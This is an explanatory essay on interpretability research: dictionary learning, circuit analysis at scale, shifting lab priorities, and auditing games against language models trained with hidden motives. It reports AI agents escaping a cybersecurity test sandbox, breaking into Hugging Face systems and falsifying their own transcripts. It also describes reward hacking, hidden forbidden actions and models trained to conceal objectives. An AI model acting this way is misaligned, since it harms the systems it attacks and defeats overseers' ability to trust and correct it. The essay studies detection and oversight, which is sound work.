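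### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Less than eight months later, Anthropic's team published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each of its three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active entries per token. The training loss fell smoothly as the team used more computing power, so they could use smaller runs to predict good settings for the largest one.

Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table gives the size of each dictionary, the approximate number of entries that were active, and the number of entries for San Francisco.

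| Entries | Share dead | Entries in use | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The dictionary entries were still clearer than neurons in this much larger model. The team had Claude 3 Opus label 100 randomly chosen entries and 100 randomly chosen neurons and predict their activity, and its predictions were significantly better for the entries on average. Most of the entries the team checked were also not copies of single neurons, since for 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

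Some entries represented quite abstract ideas. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes one that was active when a programmer had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The entry also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

When the researchers then set the entry's activity to three times its normal maximum, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. When they set it to a large negative value and showed the model faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the error. The entry therefore affects how the model handles errors, as well as responding to them.

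OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an autoencoder that keeps the *k* most active entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. This controls the number of active entries directly and avoids the usual penalty, which is known to make the autoencoder underestimate how active the remaining entries are.

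With the reconstruction in place of its own activity, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*. In 2019 Goh had said that an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy, and the GPT-4 dictionary fell far short of that standard. OpenAI also said that many of the dictionary's entries were still hard to interpret, either because they had no clear pattern or because they also responded to unrelated things.

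### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activity accounted for at least 65% of its variance, so as much as 35% was missing. That percentage doesn't show whether the missing part matters, so the Anthropic team looked for specific things that the model could recall but that had no feature in the dictionary.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave the model the name of each borough and had a person judge whether any of the five most active dictionary entries had a label specific to that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

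A reconstruction can contain information that has no entry of its own in the dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that one entry for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City, even though someone searching the dictionary for New York City would find no entry with that label.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing from the dictionary. The team looked at whether chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own entries, and compared this with how often their names appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. A concept had about an even chance of having its own entry if its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of entries in use. With 12 million entries in use, that means about once in 12 million words. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would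 need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use.

This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting a model for danger, because a hidden goal or knowledge of an obscure weapon could easily be rarer in text than a London borough. The training data for the Sonnet dictionaries also contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, though that is how most people use the model. It contained no images either, yet the entries responded sensibly to them, so the method can sometimes generalise well beyond its training data.

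The team thought Claude 3 Sonnet probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model did. They concluded that the field needed "significantly more efficient algorithms".

### Entries that split

Larger dictionaries also split single features from smaller ones into several. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. Bricken and colleagues found that one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. They could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it, which turned out to contain ordinary text.

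The division into letters and digits probably comes from how the model divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so after a single digit the next token is unlikely to be another digit. The split entries therefore reflected a real difference in what the model should predict.

But entries don't always split neatly as a dictionary grows. One dictionary had more than a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts, and entries sometimes merged as well as split. Bricken and colleagues guessed that there is an ideal set of features, which a large enough dictionary would find and smaller ones usefully summarize. If they are right, the choice of size matters less than it seems, but if they are wrong, a model may have no definite number of features.

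The researchers had some evidence that the features weren't accidents of a single run. They trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and built a separate dictionary for it. The features for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 all had close counterparts in the second dictionary, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. These were four of the clearest features, though, so the result is weak evidence that less distinct ones, such as the many features for "the", would also recur.

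Splitting can also leave gaps in an entry that looks complete. The main Arabic entry was often inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", because a different entry responded to it. Such gaps matter more to someone monitoring a model for a dangerous topic than to someone browsing the dictionary, because a correctly labelled entry may miss some of the cases it appears to cover.

The Anthropic researchers found this kind of failure hard to measure in Claude 3 Sonnet. They could check that an entry's strong activations matched its label by reading the text that activated it. But they would have needed an unbiased sample of text that should activate the entry to find out how often it failed to, and such a sample is hard to collect for an abstract idea.

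### Labels as a replacement for the network

Researchers could run a stricter test of understanding than the reconstruction by hiding the entries' real activity, having a language model predict it from the labels alone, and feeding those predictions back into the network. If the network still worked, the labels would describe most of what the layer was doing.

Bricken and colleagues considered this and estimated that a simple version with 100,000 entries would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices. A proper test would need many passages. They used the cheaper reconstruction test, which measures the directions in the dictionary but not the accuracy of the labels.

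This leaves the field without a direct measure of success. The training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions, which researchers hope will also be understandable. But when the Anthropic team tried a different penalty, the numerical scores improved while the features became harder to interpret, and the team didn't know why.

Researchers need such a measure to tell whether a new kind of autoencoder is an improvement. In the toy models, they could compare the features an autoencoder found with the true features, because they had created those features themselves, but nobody has a list of the true features of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4.

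### Dictionaries compared with probes

Building a dictionary is a lot of work if a developer only wants to detect one thing, such as insecure code or deception. A linear probe trained on labelled examples is an obvious alternative.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* compares dictionary entries with simple probes for a few concepts. The researchers built each probe from the examples they had used to find the dictionary entry, subtracting the model's activity on the negative examples from its activity on the positive ones. They couldn't make sense of any of the probes by looking at the text that activated them most. In most cases, adding the probe's direction to the model's activity also failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the dictionary entry had worked.

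The comparison tested probes under poor conditions, since each was based on only one or a few examples, and the researchers said the result might not hold in general. The deception probes that did best in 2026, by contrast, were trained on more than 160,000 transcripts. A dictionary therefore has its clearest advantage when labelled data are scarce.

Dictionary learning also helps when researchers don't know what to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. The network represented whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, but researchers first assumed that it represented each square as black or white, and they couldn't find a simple direction for either. Dictionary learning doesn't require researchers to guess the network's categories in advance, as they must when they train a probe for "black".

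The original hope for circuits depended on this second advantage, which incomplete coverage harms most. A researcher can test whether a particular entry is good enough for a specific question, but has no way of knowing what the dictionary left out when looking for unknown problems.

### The 2020 hope and the 2023 forecast

The hope in the circuits essay has partly come true. Sparse autoencoders can separate a layer into units that are easier to understand than neurons, in commercial language models as well as toy models. They also recovered hidden features in InceptionV1, the network that prompted the hope. But a full separation would let researchers list all of a network's features and replace its activity without loss, and the autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 did neither. The essay also suggested training networks without neurons that carry several meanings, which failed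 when Anthropic tried it on language models.

Colin and colleagues found that features in vision models can still be hard to interpret after a dictionary has separated them, so superposition was not the only obstacle to understanding a network.

Anthropic's 2023 forecast that the remaining obstacle was engineering was also partly right, since it held for applying the method to bigger models. The team trained dictionaries thousands of times larger than the one it had studied most closely, and progress was regular enough for engineers to plan around.

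The hope was too optimistic as a forecast about interpreting large language models. In May 2024 the same team described some of the remaining problems as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research". One was that there was no true answer to score a dictionary against. Another was that a single feature may be spread across several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer captures only part of it. The team was also increasingly worried that interference between features affects the weights as well as the activity, which would make circuits hard to read even with a perfect dictionary.

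The first of these problems was already visible when Anthropic made the forecast. Bricken and colleagues had written in the 2023 paper that they could not find a satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. Engineers can improve a system steadily once they can measure how good it is, but how to measure this for sparse autoencoders was still an unsolved scientific problem.

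## The 2021 expectation that circuit analysis would scale to language models

Even with a complete dictionary of features, researchers would still have to work out how the features affect one another to explain how a model reaches an answer. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought in 2019 that people could do this for an entire network and turn the network into readable code, even if the code ended up as long as the Linux kernel.

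In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah told Rob Wiblin that the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He called scale "the main downside of circuits", but he was optimistic because he could see several ways to overcome it.

### The size of the gap

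GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit:

$$\frac{175{,}000{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 3{,}500{,}000$$

The symmetry of the curve circuit encouraged Olah because it had made the circuit about 50 times simpler to understand. If researchers could simplify all of GPT-3 by the same factor, the ratio would fall from 3.5 million to 70,000. That would close about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, so they would need roughly four independent simplifications of this size to close all of it.

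Even this is too generous, because it counts the symmetry twice. Olah's team had already used symmetry to understand the curve circuit, reducing its 50,000 parameters to the equivalent of about 1,000. If GPT-3 had just as much symmetry, its 175 billion parameters would shrink to 3.5 billion, still 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit's 1,000. Symmetry could narrow the gap only if language models had more of it than curve detectors do, and it is hard to see where it would come from, since words don't have rotated versions as curves do.

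Olah made the Linux comparison before GPT-3 existed, but it shows roughly how much a readable program would have to compress the model. The Linux kernel had about 28 million lines of code in early 2020. A program of that length describing GPT-3 would have to account for about 6,000 parameters per line, which would leave eight lines for the whole curve circuit.

Olah also suggested using more people. He didn't think it crazy to have 1,000 people systematically auditing networks once the stakes were high, and Wiblin asked why not 10,000 or 100,000. GPT-3 is the size of 3.5 million curve circuits. The table shows how long the work would take if each person understood one such circuit a month.

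| People | Circuits per person | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 292 |
| 10,000 | 350 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 3 |

The figure of a month is an assumption, and the table leaves out the work of fitting the circuits together. But it still shows why Olah needed more than extra staff. A thousand auditors could not finish examining GPT-3 in a lifetime, and developers would have replaced the model long before a hundred thousand auditors finished.

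### The routes past it

Olah thought that scaling up circuit analysis unchanged was more plausible than people assumed, though not the approach he considered most promising. His view depended partly on his forecast that features would become clearer in stronger models, and partly on motifs, which are patterns of connection that recur throughout a network. A researcher who understands a motif can understand it everywhere it appears. Olah borrowed this idea from systems biology, where Uri Alon and others had made sense of biological networks by finding their recurring patterns.

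Some motifs save much more work than others. In a union, a neuron responds to either of two cases, such as a dog's head facing left or right. Olah said that spotting unions didn't help much. Most of the savings had come from symmetry.

His more ambitious idea was to study larger structures. He had noticed clusters of neurons that did similar things, and regions where all the weights followed a systematic pattern, which reminded him of tissue in an animal's body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't need to analyse the foot, a researcher worried about manipulation might find the part of a model involved in social reasoning and examine only that part closely. Researchers would then treat circuits as mathematicians treat axioms. They would rarely reason in terms of them, but could go back to them to check a claim about something larger.

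Olah considered automating the analysis with AI systems a good fallback, but it was not his favourite option. This was partly for aesthetic reasons, as he liked the idea of humans understanding things. He also worried that the proposals combined immature ideas from alignment with immature ideas about circuits, which gave them more ways to fail.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers soon found circuits in language models, starting with small ones. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a model with about 120 million parameters, does this. It traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Some of these heads detect that John has already appeared, others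 use that information to direct attention away from John, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

To test the explanation, the researchers kept the circuit and replaced the other heads' activity with averages. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads copied it instead. A researcher who tests a component by removing it may therefore wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

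The 87% figure is for one narrow skill, tested on sentences built from templates, in GPT-2 small, which is about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-3. It doesn't measure how much of the whole model researchers understood.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They wanted to know how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to the letter that labels it when it answers multiple-choice questions.

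The methods for finding the relevant parts worked as they had in small models, but explaining what those parts did was harder. Some attention heads seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as "second item". When the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. Chinchilla has 40% as many parameters as GPT-3, so the methods had nearly closed the gap in model size, but only for one small step in one kind of question.

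In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic combined circuit analysis with learned dictionaries of features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their method replaces the model's neurons with dictionary features and traces how they influence one another as the model responds to a prompt, producing a diagram called an attribution graph. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

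The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that their successful cases captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Even a good attribution graph explains the model's response to only one prompt, whereas Olah's handwritten curve detectors worked on any image because the explanation behind them was about the model's weights.

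In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed the model, training language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text in computer code, became small enough for a person to follow completely. This is the closest anyone has come to readable code in a language model. However, making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

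None of these studies found a simplification comparable to the symmetry of curve detectors. Researchers have made progress mainly by studying a single behaviour or prompt and ignoring the rest of the model. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it avoids Olah's scaling problem.

### Translating activity into text

The most striking new tools of 2026 translated a model's internal activity into ordinary language instead of tracing circuits. Anthropic had described an early version in December 2025: activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activity.

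Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for anyone to ask a question. Their method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of numbers recorded inside the model, *h*, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers:

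$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, then trains both copies together to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Because the activity has to pass through written text, rather than through a small number of dictionary entries as in a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to label anything afterwards.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for three Anthropic models including Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. For example, the descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. The training doesn't reward the text for being readable or true, so in principle the two copies could have developed a private code that looks like English but means something else. The researchers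 checked their main cases with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts, and they used the tool when auditing Opus 4.6 before its release.

Those checks are important because an accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains useful information about the activity, not that every sentence in it is correct. A correct description also covers only what the model represents at one point, without explaining which weights led to it. Knowing that a model believes it is being tested is valuable, but it isn't enough to predict when the model will form that belief.

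Another tool, the Jacobian lens, is simpler. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change to each number in one list changes each number in another. Researchers average these tables over many positions in a text to get a fixed rule for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions were noisy enough to spoil the average. Their version sorts similar activity into groups, makes a separate table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they asked readers to treat the work like early results shared at a lab meeting.

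The paper that introduced the lens also came closest to finding the large-scale structure Olah had hoped for. Anthropic describes the finding as a mental workspace in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

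If this is right, an overseer worried about deliberate scheming would know to look in the workspace first. But a harmful habit might be part of the automatic processing, and an overseer who studied only the workspace would miss it.

The field has also come to depend on automation. GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, and in the 2026 method language models write the descriptions and help check them. The 2026 paper lists 20 authors, far fewer than 1,000 auditors. Olah's concern about extra ways to fail still applies, since a misleading description may come from the model under study or from the model describing it.

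### DeepMind gives up on complete reverse engineering

By then, one of the leading teams had changed its goal. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studied networks as mechanisms as Olah did, wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. It would now work directly on problems that mattered for making AGI go well, choosing those its members were best placed to solve.

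The team acknowledged that interpretability had produced useful results, but said these came from "highly-incomplete" understanding. Near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach to them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves open the possibility that it could work with more time and investment, and does not call for others to stop trying.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had influenced this decision. The team spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful, so a better score was hard to interpret. The team learned more when it tested the concrete prediction that a probe built from a few dictionary features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found that it mostly did not.

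The team therefore recommended proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal. Its main example was an Anthropic audit in which researchers weakened a model's awareness that it was being tested and learned something important about the model without reverse engineering it. Neel Nanda also began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this example.

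DeepMind's team also wrote that most existing techniques struggled with large models acting over many steps in complicated environments. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability".

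The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had researched how to falsify them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. Reading the model's internal activity would have been a useful check, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Five years after Olah's interview, Henry found no sign in the published reports on this major failure that anyone had examined the model's internals during the incident. This is stronger evidence about access and preparation than about whether circuit analysis could have worked.

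### The case for continuing

Some readers of DeepMind's post thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that their benefits are almost impossible to predict. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people can greatly reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

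This disagreement is more about safety than about neural networks. Complete understanding can wait if partial tools can prevent most disasters, but even useful partial tools may not be good enough if a single missed failure could be catastrophic.

Cammarata, who helped start the circuits work, offers a different defence in his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field abandoned direct study of neurons because of a mistake. He and Olah had found the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car signal seemed to spread across dog neurons. He now says they misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the car signal from that combination of neurons.

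He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size.

Cammarata found that small networks used coarser concepts rather than confused ones. For example, a small network had one car neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into several. This challenges Olah's explanation that weak models are hard to read because they lack capacity. If Cammarata is right, the original network was hard to read mainly because of its design.

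His results for language models are more surprising. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each of these two sides is a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only about 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, by contrast, the rater could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron.

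Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because people see only the end of a gradual process. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who didn't know this history, the neuron would seem to combine two unrelated things.

If these findings hold up, they would solve one of the worst problems with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's dictionary may leave out an important feature without anyone noticing, but a network has a fixed number of neurons, so an inspector can list every one. The findings would also make Olah's 2019 suggestion of inspecting every neuron look much more sensible than it did a few years ago.

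The evidence is still preliminary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as "one thing". The "diy" example shows how flexible the second judgement can be, because someone who knows a neuron's history can connect meanings that would otherwise seem unrelated. Predictions from people who had seen only the labels would be stronger evidence.

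Even correct labels for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Qwen3-32B has billions of weights connecting them, and a researcher would still have to find out which combinations matter for a given behaviour. Cammarata's results make the parts look easier to understand, which was Olah's first way past the gap, but they don't show that anyone can follow the whole computation.

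### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed course. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It would now concentrate on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with broader studies of how models think. Lindsey was also the first author of the 2025 study that used attribution graphs.

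One reason was that other ways of monitoring models may be getting worse. Developers can often catch a problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but only if the model writes down what matters. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

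Another reason was that AI systems had begun to cause real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know how a model was reasoning when it acted. Unlike the published investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's investigations had involved its interpretability team.

The team had also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but translating its activity into text was proving practical. Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools on models in use, though Lindsey said they were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

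Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had found a route to complete understanding that looked quick enough to remain its main focus. This is fairly strong evidence against the optimism of 2021, because their researchers knew the methods well and had good reasons to want them to succeed. It doesn't prove that complete understanding is impossible, since a team may postpone an achievable goal when an urgent problem comes up, and Lindsey gave urgency as a reason for the change of priorities.

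### How far up Olah's ladder

Olah had told Wiblin in the 2021 interview that, at best, researchers would understand everything inside a transformative AI system and be confident that nothing in it was unsafe. Failing that, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative at that moment. If even that was too hard, they might catch problems with some probability and get another chance to train the model. Catching some problems would also help show society how common they were becoming as AI improved.

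Nobody fully understands even GPT-2 small. Researchers best understand the circuits for choosing a name and closing a quotation, but Olah wanted to understand the parts of a model that matter for safety. Deception probes come closer to that goal, but they don't explain how a model deceives, and they miss some kinds of lies.

Researchers have reached the most modest goal, catching problems some of the time. Anthropic's monitors are one example, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes another. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, and its probes can look for that signal while a model is working.

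These tools draw little on circuit analysis. Researchers use them to read a model's activity without having to explain the weights that produced it. Olah had hoped that even if researchers could understand only part of a model, they would understand that part thoroughly. The tools now in use cover large models but give researchers a much shallower understanding of them.

The expectation that circuit analysis would scale was partly correct. Researchers can find circuits for particular behaviours in models with tens of billions of parameters, and sometimes explain them. But they can't combine these explanations into an account of the whole model, which was the purpose of scaling up.

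Cammarata's findings could improve this verdict if they lead to explanations that work without the original network, as the handwritten curve circuit did. A similar test for a language model would be to rebuild a whole layer from an explanation of its neurons and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

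## The auditing game and the hope of catching problems before release

In 2021, Olah's most modest hope was to catch some problems and get another chance to train the model. In 2019, Hubinger had listed this first among four uses for interpretability. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* calls it a "mulligan", golf slang for a free second try after a bad shot. Developers who find that a model has learned something dangerous can discard it and train another.

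Hubinger expected inspection to help "quite a lot" with ordinary failures, as long as the model wasn't trying to deceive the tools. One such failure is a model that pursues something that merely accompanied good behaviour in training. He also hoped developers would keep inspecting their systems as they built more capable ones, and so find flaws early.

Inspecting a model before release helps little if inspectors find flaws only by luck. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the images it gets wrong. Otherwise, they could run the network on thousands of photographs and find the error by chance, without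 learning anything about how the network works. Olah hoped that researchers who could reliably find flaws planted by other people could also find flaws that nobody had planted.

### Hubinger's plan for an automatic auditor

*Automating Auditing* (Hubinger, 2021) adapted the game to language models. Hubinger wrote the proposal in August for Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation. A judge specifies how the model should behave, perhaps only that it should complete text as an average person on the internet would. An attacker then modifies a model to violate the specification as badly as possible without the auditor noticing. The auditor can examine the model's internals, but not the training data or the original model, and has to describe what is wrong. The judge scores the description.

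In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of politics. The auditor notices that the model brings up politics too often but misses the bias, and gets a medium-low score. In another example, the attacker teaches the model false facts about capital cities, and the auditor finds the errors by examining how the model stores its knowledge.

Hubinger dropped the 2019 ban on looking at errors. He wanted to let auditors run the model on any text, so that interpretability tools would "actually have to prove their usefulness" against ordinary testing. The attacker had to plant flaws that testing would miss.

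The ambitious step was to replace the human auditor with a language model, while the attacker and the judge remained human. Hubinger thought the machine learning techniques of 2021 could do this. Researchers would first build tools for human auditors, then train a language model on many examples of altered models, each paired with a description of the alteration. Once the language model's reports became reasonable, people would score them. He expected the first automatic auditors to be much worse than humans.

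Hubinger chose this project mainly because he worried about deceptive models. He was "very pessimistic" about detecting one once training had produced it, and hoped researchers would learn from the game how to prevent deception during training. More generally, he thought most interpretability research offered what he called best-case transparency, in which researchers understand some things about a model very well, whereas an auditor has to worry about whatever they have missed. He also thought that if the project failed, researchers would at least know of a specific kind of attack that no auditor could detect.

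A reviewer of the post reported that Hubinger had in mind a research team working for years. The reviewer guessed that in most short tournaments the auditors "would just fail, in a boring way".

### A hidden motive in Claude

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which people played the auditing game on a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later ran their own test, describe the target as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret motive. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The target's motive was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things they score highly by mistake.

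The researchers planted this motive in two stages. They first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this. To win, an auditor had to find the motive behind the biased behaviors, so noticing chocolate in every recipe was not enough.

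*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams played without knowing the answer and three won. This was much better than the reviewer had expected from a short game. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in the earlier work on this model "crucially relied on training data access", which Hubinger's rules had denied to the auditor. An auditor with the data can find the invented study by searching for it, but a developer whose model has picked up a bad goal may have no such document to find.

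### Agents that repeat the game

A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers avoided this limit by having an AI agent investigate the same model many times from the same starting point. The agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

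The researchers found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. But the two may have helped in much the same way. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the autoencoder was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating data.

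Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid this problem with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activity into text. They trained the translator only on general text and did not let the agent search the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the translator, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read a translation of the model's activity that labelled this behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

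This is better evidence for inspection than the earlier successes because the information came from the model. Still, more than five in six audits missed the motive. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. When they trained a translator on a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor reading that layer would have seen the biases without the motive behind them.

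### Inspection compared with conversation

Tools can't be ranked well by testing them on a single planted motive. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that explicitly penalised confessions.

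An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous, since someone auditing a real model would still have to find out which of the ten to believe. The table gives some of the overall results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
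|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts that make the model continue plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agent neglected them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

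Tools that used the model's internals helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against confession. On these models, the agent's average success rate was 40.2% with conversation alone and 46.9% with an internal tool. After the harsher training, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with internal tools than with conversation alone. The harsher training had penalised only what the models wrote, so a developer can't assume that inspecting a model's internals will keep working just because nobody has trained the model against it.

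Some tools did much better on particular models than they did on average. One model was biased against AI regulation but revealed this only when discussing specific laws. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by conversation, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activity. With the best prompting tools, it found the bias in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped with this one, but when the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then worked out the hidden behavior in nearly every run.

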